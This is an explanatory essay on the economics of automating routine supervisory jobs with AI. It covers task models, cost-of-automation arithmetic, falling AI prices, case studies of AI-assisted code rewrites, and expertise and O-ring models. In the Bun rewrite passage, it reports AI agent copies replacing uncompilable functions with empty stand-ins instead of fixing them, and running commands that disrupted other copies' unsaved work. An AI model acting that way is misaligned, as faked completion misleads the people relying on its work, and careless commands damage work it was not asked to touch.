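# The Automation of Skilled but Routine Supervisory Jobs, and the Human Role That Remains as AI Models Improve

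## What routine supervisory work is and how economists analyse its automation

Routine supervisory work consists of directing, monitoring or checking what other people or machines do, mostly by known procedures, and dealing with the cases those procedures do not settle. Managers, office supervisors, software team leads and many clerks do it. AI models can now do parts of it. To study how much of it they will take over and what will be left for people, economists examine the separate tasks within a job rather than the job as a whole.

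The supervisor of an accounts payable office, for example, oversees the clerks who pay a company's suppliers. The supervisor divides incoming invoices among the clerks and moves those close to their due date up the queue. The supervisor also approves payments above a set limit and reconciles records, which means comparing the company's ledger with bank and supplier statements and tracing every difference to its cause. Exceptions also go to the supervisor. These are cases that the clerk or program handling the ordinary flow cannot resolve, such as an invoice with no matching order or a supplier whose bank details changed overnight. The job also includes coaching, such as spending an hour patiently explaining the correct procedure to a clerk who keeps booking freight to the wrong account.

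US statistics group this job with office managers and customer service supervisors in one occupation. O*NET OnLine's *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers* defines the occupation as directly supervising and coordinating clerical and administrative staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the number of these supervisors at 1,436,680 in May 2025, roughly one for every eleven other office and administrative workers. Their median pay was $69,500 a year, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-1011.00*, and their median hourly pay was over a third higher than that of all US workers. A careers page also titled *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers*, which draws on the same O*NET data, lists nineteen core tasks, ranging from computing balances and reviewing payroll records to hiring,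 training and discussing poor performance.

### Watching people and watching processes

That list mixes two kinds of supervision. Supervising people means giving them work, judging how they do it, and helping or correcting them. Supervising a process means watching a flow of invoices, orders or machine readings and stepping in when something falls outside its normal range. The accounts supervisor often does both at once, since a late invoice may result from a badly designed approval step or from a clerk who is struggling.

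| Task in the accounts office | What the supervisor oversees | Could someone write the procedure down? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | People and process | Mostly: by due date, supplier and workload |
| Tracking progress | Process | Yes |
| Reconciling records | Process | Yes, though learning it can take years |
| Approving payments | Process | Yes for limits and matching documents, less so for a hunch that something is off |
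| Handling exceptions | People and process | In part; a frequent exception can become a rule |
| Coaching staff | People | Hardly |

The last column matters most for the economic analysis. Economists call a task routine if it follows a procedure that someone could write down. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) writes that calculations and the sorting of structured information count as routine "not because they are mundane" but because people can codify them fully. A job can therefore be both skilled and routine. Reconciling a ledger in four currencies, for example, takes long training, yet every step follows a rule. Tacit knowledge, by contrast, is know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into rules. A supervisor uses it when she senses that something is wrong with an invoice before finding the reason.

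### The task model

Economists have used this distinction to explain the effects of computers since Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, that computers could perform only tasks for which a programmer can state explicit rules. They predicted that computers would substitute for workers on a large scale in routine tasks such as record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service. For nonroutine tasks such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and "managing others", they predicted strong complementarity, meaning that cheap computing would make the people who do such work more productive.

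Autor and colleagues classify monitoring a process as routine work and managing people as nonroutine work. One of their examples of a routine task is monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They measured routine cognitive work with a US government score for how far a job requires meeting set limits, tolerances or standards. The sample tasks for that score include measuring bottles against a specification and verifying voter lists. They measured nonroutine interactive work with a score for directing, controlling and planning. On their model, computers should take over a supervisor's checking, while the supervisor still manages people.

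The mathematics is short. Output depends on routine labour R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour N:

Output = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much nonroutine work matters. Routine labour R and computing C are added together, so one unit of computing replaces exactly one unit of routine labour. Nonroutine labour N multiplies the result, so more routine input from either source makes each hour of nonroutine work worth more. Firms will not pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs to do it, so the routine wage falls one for one with the price of computing. If β is one half and the price of computing halves, the routine wage also halves. Firms then use four times as much routine input per unit of nonroutine labour, with computers supplying all of the increase. The nonroutine wage doubles, and workers who can switch to nonroutine tasks do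 so.

American data from 1970 to 1998 are consistent with this. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs on a percentile scale fixed to the workforce of 1960, and found that the average routine cognitive content of work fell by 8.7 points while nonroutine interactive content rose by 11.5. Routine work had still been growing in the 1960s, before computers spread, and the later shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The shifts also occurred within occupations. Jobs where computer use rose quickly lost routine content but kept their titles, so counting the workers in each occupation would miss this change.

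### Why the middle emptied out

Bookkeepers, typists, inventory clerks and machine operators had the jobs with the most codifiable content, and their pay was in the middle of the range. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, describes these workers as having "mass expertise", meaning that they needed literacy, numeracy and training, and their employers wanted them to follow rules and use little discretion. This made them useful to industrial offices and made their work easy to program. Better-paid managers and professionals relied on judgment, while lower-paid cleaners and care workers relied on sight, dexterity and common sense, which almost everyone has but nobody could program.

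Employment therefore shifted from middle-skill jobs towards high-skill and low-skill ones, a pattern economists call job polarization. By Autor's figures, sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, and middle-wage jobs lost share in all sixteen European Union countries for which he gives data. The number of middle-skill jobs still rose for most of that time, but more slowly than the number of other jobs. The absolute falls, of 5 to 15 percent, came after 2007, in a deep recession, so computers cannot be their only cause. Autor also suggests in a footnote that many of the middle managers who lost their jobs when firms removed layers of management had "arguably" been doing routine information processing. If so, being a manager gave little protection to people whose work could be reduced to rules.

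### What changes when machines learn from examples

Traditionally, computers could automate a task only if a programmer understood it well enough to write out the rules. Autor named this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. In 2014 he thought the obstacles to automating judgment and common sense "remain immense", though he noted that computer scientists were trying to get around them with machines that infer the rules from human examples.

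Ten years later Autor described AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". Nobody has to write the rules down any more, because a model trained on many past approvals and refusals can learn what experienced supervisors react to, including things they could not have listed. He added that AI was untrustworthy with facts and numbers, which made its strengths the opposite of older computers'. That description fit the models of early 2024 but no longer fits the best ones.

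*The Vibe-Automation of Automation* (2026) argues that such a system does not have tacit knowledge, at least not in the way a practitioner does, but offers "functional access" to patterns of practice that only skilled people could reach before. The distinction makes no practical difference to a clerk whose task disappears. It may matter more for verification, which means checking that output is correct and fit to use. A reviewer can check a reconciliation against rules, but there are no rules for checking a judgment that a supplier seems unreliable, whether a person or a system makes it.

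Researchers have not agreed on what should replace the split between routine and nonroutine tasks. According to *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025), that split no longer suffices, and several dimensions of a task have to be measured together, including creativity, social intelligence and domain knowledge. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) still uses tacit knowledge as a measure and grades it on three levels, from tasks that entry-level workers can do by following clear procedures to tasks that mostly senior professionals perform. That scale has a weakness for supervisory work because it treats seniority as a sign of tacit knowledge. The rules for the four-currency reconciliation could all be written in a manual, but the task would get a high grade because experienced people do it, and it would look safer from automation than it is.

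### What happens to the demand for people

A machine's ability to do a task does not by itself determine what happens to the people who did it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, order all the tasks in production along a line by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines do every task up to a threshold I, and people do the rest, from I to the end of the line at N. Automation raises I, and the invention of new tasks for people raises N. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income is N − I.

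When I rises, it affects employers' total pay for labour in two ways. People lose tasks and therefore a share of income, which is the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper and grows, which raises demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken. This is the productivity effect. Total pay equals the value produced times labour's share of it. If a business produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, software might take over enough tasks to cut labour's share from 60 to 50 percent. Total pay then stays at 60 only if the value produced rises by 20 percent, to 120. If the value rises by 5 percent, total pay falls to 52.5.

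Excellent machines therefore threaten labour demand less than mediocre ones, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies. These are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service. The saving depends on the worker's pay as well as on the machine, so replacing a highly paid worker yields a larger productivity effect than replacing a low-paid one.

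New tasks raise demand for labour, which counters the displacement caused by automation. Computers took over bookkeeping but also created work in database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their estimates it determines the long-run outcome. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement added back 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They inferred these rates from changes in each industry's labour share that factor prices could not explain, so the estimates would also include the effects of anything else that shifted those shares.

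*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, sex and origin, from 1980 to 2016. When automation took 10 percent of a group's tasks, the group's wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2 percent. A 10 percent gain in new tasks raised relative wages by 8.5 percent and hours by 26 percent. The study period ends before generative AI. The paper's model also assumes that every group keeps some tasks that no machine can do, so that no group becomes wholly redundant. That assumption is reasonable for studying the past, but it means the model cannot be used to predict whether a residual human role, the tasks people still do after machines take over the rest of a job, will survive much better AI.

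### Why exposure is not job loss

Many forecasts about AI and work report exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The same exposure can lead to different staffing levels. For example, if ten accounts supervisors each spend half their hours on tasks that AI can do, their job is 50 percent exposed. If the amount of work stays fixed and the company can pool the remaining tasks, it needs only five supervisors. It keeps all ten if every team needs its own supervisor in the room, if cheaper processing brings in twice as many invoices and keeps them all busy, or if it never buys the software.

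Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tool which only makes workers faster at their current tasks can still lower their pay if customers do not want much more of the output.

*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* put the number of office supervisors at 1,412,470, within 2 percent of the 2025 figure, even though accounting software took over much of the checking and record-keeping in the two decades between. The comparison is rough because the survey's methods changed and the whole workforce grew. Still, the occupation did not collapse when earlier software made the routine half of its work cheap to automate but could not do the other half.

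### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main views of how AI will affect supervisory work. The first is that AI will displace screen-based supervisory work early, because the work already runs through software and is cheap to automate. The second is that automating part of a job raises the value of the rest, at least where the rest is the expert part, as in David Autor and Neil Thompson's expertise model. The third is that people will move from producing and directing work to checking what machines produce. The fourth is that better AI models will take over the checking and the exceptions as well. Economists study this last possibility with models of knowledge hierarchies, in which each layer of an organisation solves the problems that the layer below cannot.

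They disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Are software and administrative jobs shrinking, and are firms cutting managers and office supervisors? How many people does a working system need as its error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them) falls? Does a human checker still improve the result when errors are rare, and can anyone stay attentive and skilled while checking work that is nearly always right? If the checker adds little, will a person stay in the role anyway because of law and liability?

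## The view that screen-based supervisory work is automated early because it is cheap

People who expect AI to displace office supervision early argue first that the work is already done on a screen. An accounts supervisor receives invoices, approval requests and bank statements as text and records, and she sends out her decisions the same way. To automate her work, a company needs only software that can operate the programs she uses, whereas to automate a warehouse it has to buy machines that can lift boxes. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, can already do a good deal of this on-screen work. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can take over tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes a task,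 while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

The case is stronger because trained models can be copied. A firm that spends three years training a supervisor has one trained supervisor, while a developer that trains a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The limit is computing capacity for running agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

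Supervisors also earn more than the clerks they oversee, so replacing an hour of their work saves the firm more.

### The cost condition

A firm saves money by automating a task when

machine cost + checking cost + expected cost of uncaught errors < wage cost of the task

The expected cost of uncaught errors is the error rate, times the share of errors the checker misses, times the loss from each one that gets through. With m for machine cost, v for checking, e for the error rate, s for the share missed, L for the loss and w for the wage cost, the condition is:

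m + v + e × s × L < w

Suppose the accounts supervisor costs her employer $48 an hour, roughly the median pay for her occupation with benefits added, and takes half an hour to reconcile one supplier's account, at a cost of $24. An AI agent does the same reconciliation for $6, and the supervisor spends ten minutes checking it, which costs $8. The agent gets 5 percent of reconciliations wrong, she misses one error in five, and each missed error costs the firm $600 in duplicate payments and time spent recovering them. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $600, or $6. The total is $20, so the firm automates and saves $4 per reconciliation.

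The table lowers the machine cost first, by a factor of 13 a year, and then the error rate.

| Cost of one reconciliation | Machine | Checking | Uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $6.00 | $8.00 | $6.00 | $20.00 |
| One year of price falls | $0.46 | $8.00 | $6.00 | $14.46 |
| Two years of price falls | $0.04 | $8.00 | $6.00 | $14.04 |
| Error rate also down to 0.5 percent | $0.04 | $8.00 | $0.60 | $8.64 |
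| The same, with nobody checking | $0.04 | none | $3.00 | $3.04 |

The first year of price falls saves $5.54 per reconciliation and the second saves 42 cents. After that the machine is nearly free, so further price falls save almost nothing. A lower error rate removes most of the expected loss. Checking then makes up over 90 percent of the cost, which gives the firm a reason to drop it. The check costs $8 and saves e × 0.8 × $600, where e is the error rate, so it pays for itself only while the error rate is above one in sixty. At the original 5 percent, errors would have cost $30 per reconciliation without the check, more than paying the supervisor to do the whole job.

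The wage also matters. If a clerk who costs $30 an hour had done the reconciliation, the half hour would have cost $15 in wages, and the firm would have lost money by switching to the $20 machine process. With the other figures unchanged, the firm would automate the supervisor's half hour before the clerk's.

A firm can look up its wages and its AI bill, but it usually has to guess the loss from an error, and the guess can reverse the result. Proponents rightly insist that the comparison include the supervisor's own errors. Suppose a missed error means paying $60,000 into a fraudster's bank account. The checked process in the fourth row then costs $68, compared with $24 for the supervisor's half hour if her errors are ignored. But if she lets through one such payment in a thousand when she works alone, her errors add $60 on average, bringing her cost to $84. High stakes favour whichever process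 makes fewer costly mistakes, and that need not be the one with a person doing the work.

### How fast the machine cost is falling

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests covering mathematics, the sciences and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

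The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because AI companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. The slower rate would make little difference to the accounts office, since its $6 machine cost would still drop to 27 cents in two years.

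A better reason for caution is that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what firms pay, as the two authors acknowledge. AI companies also make losses, so investors may be subsidising part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of running the newest and best models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Both trends can hold at once because a reconciliation is about as hard this year as last, so a firm can move it to ever cheaper models, while an exception that only the best model can handle may get more expensive.

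The most important objection for the cost condition came from a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, who wrote that the falling price is the price of getting an answer, while the price of completed work also includes retries, verification and the person who signs off. The price of completed work probably falls much more slowly. In the example, the machine cost falls 13-fold a year for two years, which cuts it by more than 99 percent but cuts the total cost by 30 percent.

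### Two rewrites and what they cost

Software offers the clearest real cases, because engineers have published what they spent. Translating a large program from one programming language to another is mostly routine, since the old program defines what the new one must do, but it takes long experience with both languages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. GitHub also translated the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, and Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of that size "wasn't affordable before agents".

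| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of the old language, Zig | More than 800,000 lines of the new one, Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer | One lead engineer, with teammates building connecting code and reviewing |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

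The GitHub figures for time, staff and cost come from *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), and *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate of the alternative. Compared with Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years, the Bun bill was cheaper if an engineer cost more than $55,000 a year, not counting Sumner's own 11 days. Nearly every employer of such engineers pays more than that.

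The Bun account also shows which supervisory tasks the software took over. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Anthropic's Claude model how patterns in the old code should map to the new, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner had as many as 64 copies of Claude work on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. When the translated program produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a script sorted them by component and divided them among the copies. Most of this was assigning work, tracking it and arranging reviews, which are familiar tasks for an engineering manager.

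Sumner still watched the whole process. Early on, some copies ran commands that disrupted the others' unsaved work. Later, when functions would not compile, copies replaced them with empty stand-ins instead of fixing them. In both cases, he changed the instructions and let the copies continue rather than correcting the code by hand.

Bun already had a test suite with over a million individual checks that did not depend on the program's language, so checking the new version took little work. Sumner merged it once every test passed on all platforms, having read much of the code but far from all of it. Nineteen known faults still got past the tests and the team later fixed them, while the new version fixed 128 faults in the old one. GitHub's team worked more gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team submitted its changes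 in 128 separate batches, with human review and normal releases continuing throughout. Even so, Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies had reason to publish a success. Neither project replaced work that people were going to do, which is a larger problem for the displacement argument. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing bugs one by one. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists further rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord and argues that AI has changed the economics of such projects. If so, cheap automation has so far created a lot of software work that nobody would have paid people to do.

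### Tests on paid work

Few offices can run a million automatic checks on their output. Two tests from autumn 2025 measured AI on a wider range of paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half the tasks, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how often AI agents complete whole freelance projects to a standard a reasonable client would accept. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the 240 projects.

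Those scores come from models that developers have since replaced several times, so they are a poor guide to current ability, but the gap between them is still informative. A GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the files needed to do it. The freelance projects were longer, and many involved video, 3D models or architectural drawings, which are not part of an accounts supervisor's work. GDPval is the closer match for a single reconciliation, but not for a month of running the office, when much of the difficulty lies in finding out what the task is.

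A more recent result is less favourable to the view. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capability. None met the standard it expects of an employee. This means that the costs of checking and errors were still well above zero for the best models on sale. It does not rule out automation, because a firm can profit from work below that standard if correcting it is cheap enough.

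### From tasks to managers

Proponents extend the argument from single tasks to management. Managers spend much of their day collecting progress reports, passing decisions down, and telling one team what another has changed. An AI agent that reads every ticket and message can collect and relay this information at almost no cost per message. Each manager could then oversee more people, so the firm would need fewer managers. Some companies give this reason when they announce cuts.

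Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, turns this into a model. He calls a firm's stock of coordinating AI "agent capital" and writes it as K. Each worker takes up a share c of the manager's time, so the manager's span of control, the number of workers one supervisor oversees, can be at most 1/c. Agent capital reduces c from its starting value c₀ towards a floor f:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

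The parameter γ sets how effective the AI is at saving time. The floor f is the time that consequential decisions still need from a person, however good the AI is at routine coordination. Farach means decisions that could take the work in quite different directions and that nobody can easily try out first. His example is a newspaper editor deciding whether to run a contested story. An accounts supervisor faces such a decision when she must choose whether to stop paying a key supplier she suspects of fraud.

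In a firm with 1,000 workers, each of whom uses a tenth of a manager's time, the span is 10, and the firm needs about 111 managers by Farach's formula, N / (span − 1). If agent capital grows until γK equals 9, AI removes nine tenths of the time it can save. If f, the share of a manager's time that each worker needs regardless of AI, is zero, the span rises to 100 and the firm needs about 10 managers. If f is 4 percent, the span rises to about 22 and the firm needs 48. With f at 4 percent, more AI cannot raise the span past 25 or reduce the number of managers below about 42.

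The argument therefore depends on f, which Farach assumes rather than measures. He wrote in an earlier version of his paper that a floor would leave its main scenarios qualitatively unchanged, but he withdrew that claim in the September 2026 version. The evidence he cites for a floor is indirect. In a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, AI models chose correctly on 62.3 percent of decisions when the deciding evidence was already available, but on only 21 percent when obtaining it would take substantial later work. The tasks came from software and research projects, and Pan and colleagues did not report how well people did on the same choices. Training and advice from earlier attempts also improved the models' results, so the 21 percent figure may not last.

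Farach's paper also contains a good reply for the proponents. When an option becomes cheap to try, a decision that used to need judgment can become an experiment. For years, rewriting Bun would have meant committing a small team for a year, with no way to find out beforehand whether it would work. In 2026 Sumner set aside a week to test a rewrite, and within days enough of the tests were passing that he decided to go ahead. Cheap AI lowered the floor itself in that case. It cannot do so for the supplier suspected of fraud, because the firm cannot stop paying, see what happens, and then undo the decision.

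### Integration, undocumented context and slow adoption

The cost condition leaves out the cost of installing the system. Someone has to connect the agent to the ledger, the bank and the approval software, set its permissions and test it. If that costs $150,000 and the firm saves $4 per reconciliation, it needs 37,500 reconciliations to break even, which takes seven and a half years at 5,000 a year. With the later saving of $15.36, from the row with cheap machines and few errors, it takes just under two years. At that same saving, an office that does 500 a year would still need nearly twenty years.

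Proponents answer that integration is itself software work, which agents are making cheaper. The two rewrites support this well. Proponents also argue that an agent that operates ordinary screens may need no special connection. This argument is weaker for now, because if an agent fails more than a quarter of its computer tasks, someone has to notice which ones.

Undocumented context is a harder problem, because the firm may not know what is missing. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes old codebases in which institutional knowledge and other teams' expectations "live outside the tree", or outside the stored code. An agent working there unsupervised may produce something that runs but has the wrong design. Accounts offices also depend on undocumented knowledge. For example, a supplier might bill twice every December and send a credit note in January, and only the supervisor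 knows to wait for it. In one OpenAI project, three engineers directing agents produced about a million lines of code in five months. They avoided the problem by starting with an empty repository, which few established businesses can do.

The reply is that a firm has to write such knowledge down only once. A new employee needs months to absorb it, and the firm must repeat the training when that employee leaves, whereas every copy of an agent can read the same guide before it starts work. Sumner's three-hour conversation served 64 copies, but he had written the first version of Bun himself and knew what to put in the guide. A firm that lets its experienced supervisors go before asking them about things like the December invoices may learn what they knew only after errors occur.

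Firms may be slow to adopt automation even where it would save them money. Sumner could start a rewrite on his own authority, while a finance department has to satisfy its auditors, its bank and its software suppliers. Rapidly falling prices also give a firm a reason to wait. The accounts office in the example gives up $20,000 in savings by delaying a year, so waiting pays if the price of the $150,000 project will fall by more than about 13 percent in that time. Proponents can accept this and still expect adoption to be fast once it starts. When the saving reaches $15.36 per reconciliation, a year's delay costs about $77,000, and the project's price would have to halve within the year for waiting to pay.

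## The view that automating part of a job raises the value of the rest

The cost condition applies to one task at a time, so it doesn't tell us what happens to the accounts supervisor once an AI agent reconciles the supplier accounts for her. She still settles exceptions and coaches clerks, and her pay now depends on how much that work is worth to the firm and how many other people could do it. Some economists expect both to change in her favour. They argue that removing the easy tasks makes a job harder, so fewer people can do it, and that a worker with fewer tasks does each of them better.

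### Harder jobs and easier jobs

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) define expertise as the ability to do a specific task, and say it earns a premium only if it is scarce. In lecture slides with the same title, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but the median controller earns $137,380 a year and the median crossing guard $36,370, because far fewer people can do a controller's job.

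In their model, each worker has a level of expertise e between 0 and 1 and can do any task up to that level but none above it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, the hardest of which has level φ. The bundle also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which need no expertise and always stay with people. Machines do every expert task up to a level I, and anyone who takes the job must do all the rest. Hence:

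- if φ is above I, only people with e of at least φ can do the job;
- if φ is at or below I, anyone can do it.

In a job whose hardest task is at 0.6, machines take over easier tasks as I rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Each person produces more and pay rises, but throughout this period only the top 40 percent of workers qualify. When I reaches 0.6, machines take over the last task that requires expertise, so everyone qualifies. Employment in the job jumps, and pay immediately drops to the level of other jobs that require no expertise.

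When machines take over part of a job, pay rises only under two assumptions. The machines must be productive enough, which rules out "so-so" technologies that save little money, and a price cut of 1 percent must raise sales of the occupation's output by more than 1 percent. The formal model assumes that machines take over the easiest tasks first, but the reasoning applies to any order of automation. If software takes over a job's hardest task first, more people can do the job and it pays less.

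To test this, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise distinct from pay or schooling. They used the rarity of the words in official task descriptions. Specialists coin words for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so a task whose description requires the word "conduit" is probably specialised. Their index scores each word by how often it occurs and how widely its use is spread across subjects. "Elasticity" counts as expert because it appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious", which is also rare, does not because it appears across many subjects. They corrected the scores with a list of words familiar to fourth-grade pupils, since "mop" would otherwise be scored as a technical term.

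They then compared the tasks listed for 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018, matching descriptions by meaning. They compared the changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment from 1980 to 2018. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 1.8 percent relative to other occupations and its employment fell by about 5 percent. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks gained both pay and jobs.

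Autor and Thompson also tried to establish cause and effect. From each occupation's 1977 task list, they calculated how its average expertise would change if it lost every routine task. Relative pay later rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did mostly routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. It also took over the inventory clerks' tracking and price calculations, which had taken training, and left them to count goods and stock shelves.

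| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employed in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

The two occupations would have had similar exposure scores, so this is good evidence that it matters which tasks a machine takes. It is weaker evidence that automation is good for an occupation. The combined hourly pay of all accounting clerks (employment multiplied by hourly pay) was about 5 percent lower in 2018 than in 1980, because half a million jobs had gone, even though the remaining clerks were better paid.

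Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may also have run out of uses for cheaper bookkeeping, which would cut jobs without any shortage of qualified clerks. Online retailers built enormous warehouses, which must explain part of the growth in inventory jobs. Autor and Thompson also could not tell how much of the wage growth came from raises for people who stayed in an occupation and how much came from better-qualified people entering it. Across all 303 occupations, changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth that remain after accounting for broad job group and number of tasks.

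### When task qualities multiply

The argument that people do fewer tasks better goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, one bad step ruins the whole product, so the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others. Autor applied this to automation in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes his argument that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links".

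Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's limited time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is all n qualities multiplied together, so the best plan is to give every task h/n hours. If the firm automates k tasks at machine quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k:

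Output before = (a × h/n)^n

Output after = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has three tasks, and a worker who spends a third of their time on a task does it at a quality of 1. The firm automates the tasks one by one, each at that same quality.

| Tasks automated | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Output lost if the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One third | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
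| One | Half | 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Two | All of it | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Three | None | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

Automating the first task multiplies output by 2.25, although the machine does the task no better than the worker did. A machine half as good would still multiply output by 1.125. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Production stops if the worker leaves while any task still needs her, so her value to the firm rises with each task that is automated, except the last.

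The last row also shows why a firm might not automate the third task. Output falls from 3 to 1, because a worker who gives one task her full attention does it three times as well as the machine. But the firm can now produce without her, so her value to it is only the output she adds. If machines have the same quality m on all three tasks, output is 3m² with her on the last task and m³ without her, so she adds m² × (3 − m). As machines improve, this rises from 2 when m is 1 to 4 when m is 2, then falls to zero when m reaches 3.

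Adoption is also uneven when task qualities multiply. Suppose machines of quality 2 rent for the equivalent of 5 units of output per task. Automating one task raises output from 1 to 4.5, which does not cover the fee. Automating two raises it to 12, which covers both fees and leaves 2. The firm therefore automates both tasks or neither, but pricing each task separately would wrongly suggest that it will automate neither. Gans and Goldfarb also say that exposure scores, which add up tasks, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

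The size of the gain depends on the assumption that quality is proportional to time, which is optimistic for office work. A supervisor who coaches a clerk for three hours instead of one does not make the clerk three times as good. If quality rises with the square root of time, automating the first task raises output to 1.5 times its original level rather than 2.25 times, and automating the second raises it to only 1.73 times the original level.

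### Who gets the gain

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that makes jobs better and when it means fewer people are employed. His example is a lawyer who spends 36 hours a week reviewing routine documents and four on strategy. If AI takes over the review, she can spend ten times as long on each client's strategy or take ten times as many clients. If there is no demand for either, the firm needs one lawyer in ten.

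The number of jobs therefore depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, known as the elasticity of demand. If ten workers each become 2.25 times as productive and the firm passes the whole gain on to customers as lower prices, it needs about seven of them at an elasticity of 0.5, all ten at an elasticity of 1, and fifteen at 1.5. Pay stays the same in this calculation because the firm cannot spend the same gain on both lower prices and higher wages.

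Demand for an accounts payable office's work is probably inelastic, since a company does not buy more supplies when its invoices become cheaper to process. Demand for software looks more elastic, because firms are now paying for rewrites they could not afford before.

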